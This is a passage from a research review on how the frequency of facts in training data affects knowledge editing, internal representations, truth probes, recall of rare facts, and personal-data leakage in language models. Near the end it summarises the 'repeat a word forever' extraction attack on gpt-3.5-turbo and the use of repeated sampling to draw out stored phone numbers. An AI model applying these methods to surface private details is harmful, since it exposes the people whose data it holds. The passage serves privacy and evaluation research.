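In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at which words undo an edit. They used MEMIT to make 1,000 CounterFact edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then put a sentence before each test prompt. If an edit changed Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence might mention FIBA, basketball's international federation. An edit counted as successful only if the model wrote the new answer and not the old one.

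Without an added sentence, 90.9 percent of the edits succeeded. The results with added sentences depended on whether they contained rare or common words:

| Sentence contains a word linked to | Rare words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| The old answer | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| The new answer | 88.0% | 90.0% |

Rare words linked to the old answer did by far the most damage. Park and colleagues counted how often each word appeared in 4.3 million links collected from Wikidata, not how often it appeared in training data. "English" appeared 10,664 times and "Magic Johnson" once. A rare word in this sense is a distinctive clue because few other facts are linked to it.

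In a separate test with a shorter answer limit, MEMIT also succeeded less often when sentences linked to the old answer came in a user's message (73.9 percent) than when they came directly before the prompt (86.5 percent). With random sentences in the user's message, it succeeded 87.4 percent of the time, so the extra text alone was not the main problem.

The experiment varied how rare the context was, not how rare the edited fact was, but it suggests a risk for private information. Suppose a developer edits a model to update someone's employer. A former colleague's name is linked to few other facts, so mentioning it could make the model give the old employer again. Park and colleagues reduced the problem by including the subject, the old answer and the new answer in the texts used to compute the edit, and by penalizing differences in the model's internal state between contexts. With rare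 words linked to the old answer in the context, the edit's success rate rose from 72.7 to 83.1 percent.

### Changing the facts that follow from an edit

An edit can also leave a model with facts that contradict one another. If someone changes Rome's country from Italy to France, the Colosseum's country should change too. Cohen and colleagues define an edit's severity as the number of facts it should affect, and expect edits to popular subjects to be more severe. To test this, they built RippleEdits, which includes 1,000 edits to randomly drawn facts and 1,000 edits to facts about popular subjects. The popular subjects' Wikipedia pages averaged 7,377 views a day, compared with 68 for the subjects of the random facts.

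They counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions about linked facts for which the model had the necessary knowledge beforehand. These are the percentages of correct answers for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL:

| Questions about | Random subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically from the edit | 58.4 | 6.7 |
| The new answer, reached through the subject | 30.5 | 45.2 |
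| The new answer, reached from another entity through the subject | 49.8 | 21.2 |
| The same fact, using another name for the subject | 100 | 100 |
| Other correct answers that should survive | 20.0 | 100 |
| Other facts about the subject | 36.2 | 24.3 |
| Average | 49.1 | 49.6 |

The averages are almost identical, even though the model did far worse on the logical consequences of edits to popular subjects. ROME showed the same pattern on GPT-J, scoring 53.8 percent on logical consequences for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. The perfect score on other correct answers should carry less weight because there was only about one such question for every two edits.

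Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder to edit because so many facts are related to them. A flaw in ROME or MEMIT can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared when the researchers used neither method and just told GPT-3 in the prompt to imagine that the new fact was true. Its score on logical consequences was 69 percent for random subjects and 31 percent for popular ones. The two groups may also contain different types of fact, which could account for some of the gap.

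Little follows logically from a phone number, so editing one should require few other changes. But the person's employer and home town share the key that ROME edits, so the edit can change those facts too. In the table above, the model kept only about a quarter to a third of the other facts about an edited subject, whether or not the subject was popular. Recent work doesn't always test obscure subjects. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), for instance, tests linked facts only on the popular part of RippleEdits.

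### Updating facts by further training

Developers can also update facts through ordinary training, where frequency seems to have different effects. The models in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* often failed to learn updates about rare entities, and soon forgot the updates they learned about frequent ones. ROME's success in biomedicine hardly depended on frequency, perhaps because it writes the new answer directly into the weights instead of relying on the model to learn it from text. The model may still not give the new answer when the question is paraphrased.

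*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* measured how changing some facts damages others in four recent Qwen and Gemma models. The researchers replaced true answers with false ones by fine-tuning on 150 question-answer pairs for each change, mixed with unrelated questions, and then retested facts that the model had answered correctly beforehand. In one experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, 94 percent of the answers one link away from a changed fact became wrong, as did 75 percent of those five links away.

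Damage that widespread can't consist only of logical consequences. Some of it may also reflect changes in format rather than lost knowledge, because the test counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The experimenters reduced the average error rate from 79.8 to 68.0 percent by penalizing changes to the model's answers on a small set of popular facts from elsewhere in the graph. Protecting rare facts instead reduced it to 71.6 percent, and protecting randomly chosen facts reduced it to 74.7 percent. Rare facts therefore worked better than random ones, which would not be expected if popularity were all that mattered.

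### A broader test that flattens the tail

Most editing tests cover only a few kinds of fact. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *UNIEDIT* to cover more, with 311,000 entries from 25 fields of knowledge. They drew subjects from Wikidata one at a time, lowering a subject's chance of selection if it resembled those already picked. This made the distribution of subjects less long-tailed, as measured by counting nouns in the subjects' descriptions.

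UniEdit's wider range makes it a better test of editing in general, but not of how editing varies with a fact's frequency. Balancing the nouns makes common topics less dominant, but it doesn't measure how often a model saw any particular fact.

Across the editors tested, generality was higher for the natural sciences and humanities than for the social and applied sciences. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models' training data covered the first two better, but they didn't count how often the facts appeared. UniEdit's edits mostly insert facts that the models don't know, and many of its generality questions combine paraphrasing with several steps of reasoning. ROME raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the edited facts from 43.7 to 75.8 percent, but its score on the generality questions was 51.8 percent before editing and 51.4 percent after.

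## How frequency shows inside the model

ROME and MEMIT work on the vector that a model forms at the last token of a subject's name. Researchers also read that vector to find out which facts a model has learned, or add to it to change the model's answers. They often develop these methods on well-known subjects, but there is some evidence that models represent rare subjects differently.

### One matrix for a whole relation

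A model encodes a relation such as "capital of" linearly if a single matrix and a single offset turn every subject's vector into the vector for its answer. The matrix that takes France to Paris must also take Japan to Tokyo. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, write this as

$$\mathbf{o} \approx \beta W\mathbf{s} + b$$

Here **s** is the subject's vector at a middle layer, and **o** is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. *W* is estimated as the average of eight matrices, one per example, each containing the rates at which the numbers in **o** change when each number in **s** changes slightly. The offset *b* is the average over the same examples of **o** minus the example's matrix times **s**. Changes in **o** calculated this way are too small, so the factor *β* enlarges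 them.

Two scores measure how well the formula works. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the full model predict the same token. Causality measures whether the formula also works in reverse. To make a model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet, the experimenters calculate

$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W^{-1}(\mathbf{o}_{\text{guitar}} - \mathbf{o}_{\text{trumpet}})$$

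and add the result to his vector. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the formula on 47 relations in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For almost half of the relations, the formula's answer matched the model's more than 60 percent of the time. It worked badly for others, such as company CEOs, even though the researchers tested only facts that the model answered correctly.

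### Frequency thresholds

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether frequency explains the difference. They studied about two dozen factual relations in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they reconstructed the training batches and counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence, across about 2 trillion tokens. They did this for eight checkpoints, the earliest after 41 billion tokens. For GPT-J, they had only document counts from the Pile.

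Relations whose subjects and answers co-occurred more often had higher causality scores, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlations with the subject's and the answer's own frequency were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Average causality passed 0.9 at about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B, so the smaller OLMo model needed about four times as many as the larger one. Hubble's 1B and 8B models differed in a similar way when the task was to detect memorized book passages. However, these three models are too few to establish a rule.

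The OLMo thresholds held at every checkpoint, and Merullo and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter when the co-occurrences appear in training. Their data only partly support this, because text about capitals probably keeps appearing throughout training. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of the Hubble texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training and left no trace in the finished model.

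The thresholds are also averages over whole relations, so they don't mean that a model starts to encode a particular fact linearly at its thousandth mention. A model can know facts without encoding them linearly. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B's causality score for them was 44 percent. Given five examples, the model still named the right constellation 84 percent of the time.

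A follow-up, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link with co-occurrence. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the answer's own frequency. It correlated more strongly, at 0.74, with how prominent the answer already was in the subject's vector when the prompt was just the subject's name followed by "is known for". Capitals scored high on both faithfulness and prominence. Faithfulness was only 7 percent for people's mothers and fathers, and phone numbers are presumably closer to that kind of fact than to capitals.

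Rohweder and colleagues also ran a small test comparing common and rare subjects within one relation. The model correctly named the capitals of 22 countries. The formula reproduced 7 of the 9 that came from the original dataset, but only 5 of 13 others that appear less often in text. It gave Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast. With so few countries, the difference could be due to chance.

The results suggest that edits like the one to Miles Davis will often fail for rare relations, since the causality score is the success rate of such edits. But they don't show that an intervention stops working below some number of mentions. Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions without pretraining models on different counts, and they didn't test unlearning. ROME's success in biomedicine also hardly depended on frequency.

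### Estimating frequency from the model

If linear encoding reflects frequency, researchers might use it to estimate how often something appeared in a model's training data, even when those data are secret. Merullo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to OLMo-7B's scores and applied it to GPT-J. In 65 percent of cases, its estimate of how often an answer such as "The Beatles" appeared in GPT-J's training data was within a factor of ten of the true count. The figure was 42 percent when the method used only GPT-J's output probabilities and accuracy, and 31 percent for always guessing the average.

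In the other direction, from GPT-J to OLMo, the figure was 49 percent, compared with 41 percent for both alternatives. For co-occurrence counts, which are closer to the frequency of a fact, the method scored 76 percent on GPT-J, compared with 57 percent for the average guess, but only 68 percent on OLMo, compared with 67 percent.

Individual estimates can be very wrong. The method estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. The true count was 27,094. A developer could not rely on the method to find the facts that a model saw only once or twice.

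### Signals that a name is familiar

Models also represent whether they recognize a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for this signal in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) using sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got all of them wrong.

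One direction was active almost only on known names and another on unknown ones, for all four types of entity. The "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a nonexistent film called *20 Angry Men*.

These labels depend on what the model can answer, not on how often a name appears in its training data. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) compared the signal directly with popularity. The dataset contained 1,200 real Polish people and places, sorted into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. For each of 12 models, Brzezinka trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors) to tell the most popular names from the invented ones.

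In models with extra training on Polish text, the probe's score rose with popularity (average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was at most 0.11. Their probes distinguished real names from invented ones but gave obscure and famous names similar scores. Qwen3-14B answered at most 16 percent of questions correctly even for the most popular group, so a high score from such a probe doesn't mean the model knows much about someone.

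*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), traces how familiarity might determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The researchers approximated the inside of the model with a more readable one built from 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seems to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and known answers suppress this group. The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but apologizes when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, because his name is unfamiliar.

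A familiar name can suppress the apology even when the model can't answer correctly. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

For private people, the opposite error is the bigger concern. A model might have memorized someone's phone number but decline to give it because it doesn't recognize the name.

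### Turning the signal up and down

Researchers test whether these signals affect behaviour by changing them while the model runs, which is called steering. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it declined almost every question about unknown entities, and also one about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often and invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer questions. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

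Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B to reduce or increase familiarity. When familiarity was reduced, the model declined 100 percent of questions about well-known people, up from 24 percent. When it was increased, the model declined no questions about unknown people, down from 73 percent.

Lindsey and colleagues got similar results with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Turning up the "known answer" features made it name a seemingly random sport for Michael Batkin, and turning them down far enough made it decline the question about Karpathy. But turning up the "unknown name" features did not make it decline the question about Michael Jordan. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

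Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the model's own. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, instead set the "unknown" signal in the 2B Gemma model to values that occur in ordinary use, and the model declined hardly any more questions. They also copied the signal from questions about unknown entities into matching questions about known ones, but this reproduced only a small fraction of the normal difference in how often the model declines the two kinds of question. Their method did detect an effect at natural values for a different signal, linked to refusing instructions, so it wasn't simply too weak to find one.

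Che and Li also found that the model answers more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name than when it uses a rare alias. Copying the "known" signal from the common name to the alias did not recover the lost accuracy. So if a steered model starts answering questions about obscure people, its answers may be made up rather than drawn from knowledge that steering uncovered.

A direction that reliably detects a property inside a model may not be useful for changing the model's behavior. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that the direction that detects made-up entities differs from the one that changes how a model responds to them, although most of its experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition.

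### Truth probes and unfamiliar subjects

Other probes are meant to detect whether a statement is true. *The Geometry of Truth*, a 2023 paper on linear truth probes, warns that such a probe may pick up features that only correlate with truth in its training data. Familiarity is an obvious candidate, because models tend to be right more often about familiar subjects than unfamiliar ones.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with 12,293 factual questions. They divided the wrong answers into two types by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. If the prediction changed a lot, the error came from an association with the subject, as when a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. If the prediction changed little, the model was mostly guessing.

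They then trained probes to separate right answers from each type of error in LLaMA-3-8B. The table gives AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | Errors from associations | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's vector | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views alone | 0.48 | 0.87 |

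The probes detected guesses well but often missed errors based on associations. Among the least popular subjects, 94 percent of all answers were wrong guesses and 1 percent were errors based on associations. Among the most popular, the figures were 34 and 14 percent. Such probes should therefore miss a larger share of the errors about popular subjects than about obscure ones.

However, the last row of the table shows that page views separated right answers from guesses almost as well as the probes did, even though page views don't measure whether a particular answer is true. Most of the right answers were about popular subjects and most of the guesses were about obscure ones, so a probe could score highly just by detecting which subjects the model has learned about.

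A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers about equally obscure people. Cheang and colleagues didn't do this, and right answers made up only 5 percent of their least popular group. Hubble's invented biographies would work for this test, because its 8B model learned some of them well and never saw others. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) found that a probe trained on a standard set of true and false statements transferred poorly to newly generated ones, but it didn't isolate the effect of rarity.

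This gap matters most for monitoring privacy. When a model correctly recites a private person's phone number, the name is unfamiliar, so a probe that relies on familiarity would classify the number as a guess. A monitor built on that probe could miss a real leak.

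## Drawing out knowledge that was rarely seen

A model that answers a question wrongly may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to produce it. The difference matters for safety because a better prompt or more attempts can bring out a stored fact but not a missing one. Early studies of rare facts measured only whether the model answered correctly, and researchers usually took wrong answers to mean the facts were missing.

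### Accuracy on rare facts

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on trivia questions rises steadily with the number of training documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000. These counts overstate how often each fact appeared in the training data. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and only 33 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Of ten matching documents, therefore, only about three may state the fact.

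Questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder, since people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. The researchers also deleted the matching documents for a sample of questions and trained a new model on the rest of the corpus. On questions that had lost many documents, the new model did much worse than a model trained on the full corpus. Neither model could answer many of the questions that had lost only a few documents, so their scores on those were similar.

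The other classic measurement comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced PopQA, the source of UNLamb's questions. The paper sorted PopQA's 14,000 questions by the page views of their subjects. On the 4,000 least popular, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15 and 16 percent, and GPT-3 scored 19 percent. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. Both papers expressed doubt that larger models would help much with the rarest facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that competitive accuracy might require a quadrillion parameters.

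Recent models do far better on facts from obscure web pages. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about facts on which sources disagree, taken from pages that a quality filter would normally remove from training data. The three strongest models (Kimi-K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) failed outright on only 2 to 3 percent of the questions. They gave both versions of the fact about half the time, and models were more likely to give both when more pages supported the less common version.

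But a fact from an obscure page isn't necessarily rare. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which one source gives as August 26, 1910 and another as August 27. Pan and colleagues also kept a question only if other authoritative public sources supported both answers, a test that a private person's phone number would fail. *CommonWhy* (2026) found that every model it tested still did worse on obscure subjects than on well-known ones, even when the questions required the same kind of reasoning.

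### Missing or out of reach?

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each. In simplified form, a fact can be in one of three states:

- **Not stored:** the model can't supply the answer even after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it.
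- **Stored but not produced:** the model can supply the answer after reading that text, but can't reliably answer questions about the fact without it.
- **Produced on request:** the model reliably answers the questions, whether they ask for the answer or, in reverse, for the subject.

The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

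| | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Produced without reasoning, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Produced with reasoning, if stored | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The model had stored almost as many rare facts as popular ones but could produce far fewer of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that for the best models, the main problem with rare facts is now recall, not storage.

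But their definitions exaggerate the contrast. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as produced only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose the model passed each test independently, with a probability of 0.96 for popular facts and 0.89 for rare ones. It would count as storing 99.8 percent of the popular facts and 98.8 percent of the rare ones, but as producing only 85 and 63 percent. A 7-point difference on each test would look like a gap of 1 point in storage and 22 points in recall. Real tests of the same fact aren't independent, so the distortion is probably smaller.

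The effect of reasoning is better evidence for the conclusion. Reasoning let models trained for it recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly, but only 5 to 20 percent of those they apparently hadn't stored.

Storage is still a serious limit for small models. Gemma 3 failed to store 85 percent of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23 percent at 27 billion. The older models that did badly on PopQA may therefore have lacked many of the facts. The results for large models don't extend to facts that appear on a single web page. Developers often include Wikipedia in the training data several times, and other sites copy it, so a model may have been trained on even a little-read article many times.

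### Right answers that a model never gives

A model may also be able to tell the right answer from wrong ones without producing it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge by pairing each right answer to a question with each wrong one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. An internal score can also use the vectors inside the model, which the researchers read with a probe. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks the answers better than any external score.

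In one example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses"), which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of generating each answer ranked the right one higher in only three pairs, because the model strongly favoured "BMW". Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

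Across about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, the probe's average score was 40 percent higher, in relative terms, than the best external score. The difference was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts.

All the candidates answer the same question, so the probe can't be relying on how familiar the subject is, as the truth probes in the previous section may have done. It could still be relying on how familiar the answer is. When the model never gave the right answer, the researchers added it to the list, and a probe might score a real author's name above invented ones without any information about who wrote the book. The researchers also didn't sort the questions by frequency, so the experiment doesn't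 show whether rare facts stay hidden more often than common ones.

### Does reasoning help more with rare facts?

In the Gemini 3 Pro results above, reasoning added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. But the model already produced most of the popular facts, so it had only 15.4 points left to gain on them. Reasoning recovered a smaller share of the rare facts the model had missed (about 55 percent) than of the popular ones (about 73 percent).

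In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why reasoning helps even with questions that take only one step. One is that reasoning gives the model extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions was 26.2 percent, compared with 20.6 percent without reasoning.

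The other cause is that related facts help the model recall the answer. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. It also answered correctly when the researchers turned reasoning off and gave it the list with the answer removed.

Related facts help less when they are wrong. On the same set of difficult questions, 41.4 percent of final answers were correct when every fact the researchers checked in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question. A model has probably stored fewer facts about an obscure person and is more likely to invent some, so this kind of recall should work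 less well for private people, though neither study tested this.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models don't do their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, can improve that reasoning. A test with default settings may therefore understate what a model has stored.

### One attempt or a hundred

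A single attempt can understate it much more. Suppose that a model gives the right phone number in 2 percent of attempts. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

as in the earlier calculation for verbatim text. An evaluator testing 50 such numbers would expect to find one by asking once about each, and about 43 by asking 100 times.

The 2 percent must be the chance of success on each fact, not an average across facts. A model that always recalls one fact in 50 and never recalls the others also averages 2 percent, but more attempts would not draw out any more facts. Results should therefore show the success rate for each fact.

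More attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. With 100 random guesses, it would get the day and month of someone's birth right at least once about 24 percent of the time, but a seven-digit phone number only 0.001 percent of the time. One correct answer in 100 attempts is therefore strong evidence that the model has stored the phone number but weak evidence that it has stored the birthday.

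A correct answer among many wrong ones is useful mainly to someone who can check it. In *Inside-Out*, the 1,000 attempts at each question included a correct answer for 44 percent of the questions on average. The answer to which the model assigned the highest probability was right only 22 percent of the time, and the answer the probe scored highest was right 24 percent of the time.

### Training on little-known facts

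Developers also fine-tune models on questions and answers to help them use what they learned in pretraining. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found that training on well-known facts brings out obscure facts better than training on other obscure facts does.

One study took PopQA questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor" and split them into two halves, one about popular subjects and one about obscure subjects. It fine-tuned a model on one half or the other, then tested it on questions with different answers. The model scored 44.5 percent after training on popular subjects and 37.4 percent after training on obscure ones, compared with 20.1 percent without fine-tuning. The choice of training half made little difference on the most popular fifth of the test questions and more on less popular ones.

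Their explanation is that training on obscure subjects rewards guessing. A model that has stored little about the actor Edwin Wallock can still get his occupation right by naming a common one. Training on many such questions teaches it to pay attention to the word "occupation" and ignore the name. In a simplified model with one layer, they prove that the model gets a fact wrong if

$$\text{attention to the subject} \le \frac{d}{S}$$

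where *S* is how strongly the model has stored the fact and *d* is a constant. If one fact is ten times as strong as another, it can survive with a tenth of the attention. Under their assumptions, *S* grows with the number of times the model sees the fact, so rare facts are the first to disappear from its answers. They remain in the weights, where another method might still find them.

In this account, the obscure facts do harm even if the model saw them in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied facts that the model probably didn't know at all. They classed a fact as unknown if Google's PaLM 2-S never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. In fine-tuning, the model learned these facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, it made more errors on other questions. Its accuracy, in percent,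 closely followed

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where *k* is the number of known examples that the model has learned and *u* the number of unknown ones, each as a share of the whole fine-tuning set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should cost about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at its peak to 38.8 percent at the end of training. Stopping at the peak avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. The researchers tested only one model.

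*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes such errors to forgetting. On this view, learning new facts distorts the model's representations of old ones, and training the model to stay close to its earlier outputs reduces the damage. If that is right, some facts may be harder to recover than if the model were only paying too little attention to the subject's name.

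### Training a model to decline

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 percent, but right answers also fell, from 43 to 36 percent. The model was probably declining some questions that it could have answered correctly.

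Training a model to decline questions about facts it doesn't know is a reasonable way to reduce errors, but it makes rare knowledge harder to detect. The developer has to decide which facts the model doesn't know, and a test with few attempts per fact will mislabel many that it does. If the model recalls a fact in 2 percent of attempts, the developer would label it unknown 82 percent of the time after ten attempts, but 3 percent of the time after 170. Training the model to decline based on the ten-attempt test would hide many of these facts without removing them.

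Training only on the facts a model knows best isn't ideal either. In the same experiments, this gave an accuracy of 40.5 percent, while training on facts for which the model's most probable answer was right with some prompts but not others gave 43.6 percent. The improvement was mainly on other facts of this intermediate kind.

### When fine-tuning supplies the answer

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model to look for stored facts, but a correct answer afterwards doesn't prove that the model knew the fact before. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 medical terms and their mostly arbitrary identifiers, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The model gave the correct identifier for 2.8 percent of the terms before fine-tuning and 71.9 percent after 20 epochs.

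Before fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model for each identifier 50 times. Fine-tuning then taught it 98 percent of the identifiers it had given correctly at least once, but also 70 percent of those it had never given correctly. The first group took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn and the second took 11.4, so learning speed was a better clue to whether the model had already stored an identifier. It is still only a partial clue, because the second group may include some identifiers that the model had stored. Fifty attempts would miss 36 percent of facts that the model gives correctly 2 percent of the time.

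Testing the model on facts left out of the fine-tuning is more reliable. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained it on 400 terms from another medical vocabulary and tested it on 400 others. At some point in the 20 epochs, the model corrected only 5.8 percent of the identifiers it had initially got wrong. This happened more often for terms whose identifiers the original model had sometimes given, which suggests that fine-tuning brought out some stored knowledge.

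Changing the training method doesn't remove the problem of telling whether training drew out knowledge or added it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can either bring out what a model can already do or teach it something new. To find out whether a model has stored a particular phone number, an evaluator could fine-tune it on other people's numbers and then ask many times for the one left out. The evaluator should also train and test a model that never saw that number in the same way, as the best recovery tests after unlearning do.

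## Personal data in large and deployed models

Personal details vary widely in how often they appear in training data. A private person's address may be on one web page, while a company's phone number is on thousands. Private details can be common too. For example, someone who often posts to a public mailing list may include their home phone number in the signature under every message.

### Counting personal details

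The published counts for open corpora are mostly totals. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used search patterns to estimate how many phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses appear in ten corpora. Phone numbers were generally the most common. The Stack, a corpus of source code, has about 4.4 million IP addresses. The patterns also match strings that aren't personal data, so the researchers checked samples by hand. More than 80 percent of email address matches were genuine in eight of the ten corpora, but phone number matches reached that level in only five.

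A total doesn't show how often each detail repeats. The 4.4 million IP addresses could be millions of different ones, or a few default addresses that programmers copy into many configuration files. For privacy, a count of how many phone numbers appear once, twice, and so on would be more useful.

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested what 15 models had learned about 200 people by checking whether each model ranked the true value of a fact above false alternatives across several wordings of the prompt. Models had memorized more about people with a larger web presence, and larger models had memorized more. Like page views, though, web presence doesn't show how common each detail is, since a little-known person's phone number can still be in dozens of directories.

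### Extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which introduced *k*-eidetic memorization, also reported the first well-known extraction of personal details from a large language model. The researchers prompted GPT-2 with short strings from the web and searched Google for what it wrote. They recovered about 600 training examples, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, and showed that GPT-2 could reproduce text found in just one training document. However, each of the random-looking strings that the study traced to a single document appeared at least ten times in it. The study is therefore weaker evidence about text that appears only once than "one document" suggests.

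Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted far more from gpt-3.5-turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually wrote other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. OpenAI kept that data secret, so the researchers checked the output for matches of at least 50 tokens in nine terabytes of public web text. Queries costing $200 produced more than 10,000 different memorized passages.

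The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details and found that 16.9 percent contained details that also appeared in the web text. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal details, 85.8 percent contained real ones. One output was a person's email signature with contact information. These figures don't distinguish rare details from widely copied ones, because they don't show how often each detail had appeared in training. The attack was specific to that model, and the researchers gave OpenAI time to respond before publishing it.

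### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have seldom tested the extraction of rare personal details from the newest commercial models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) attacked four commercial systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its targets were books, which often have many copies online. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) targeted personal data, but in GPT-J, a much older open model. Given 5,000 blank email headers, GPT-J produced an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The researchers counted only addresses found in those emails, because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an address.

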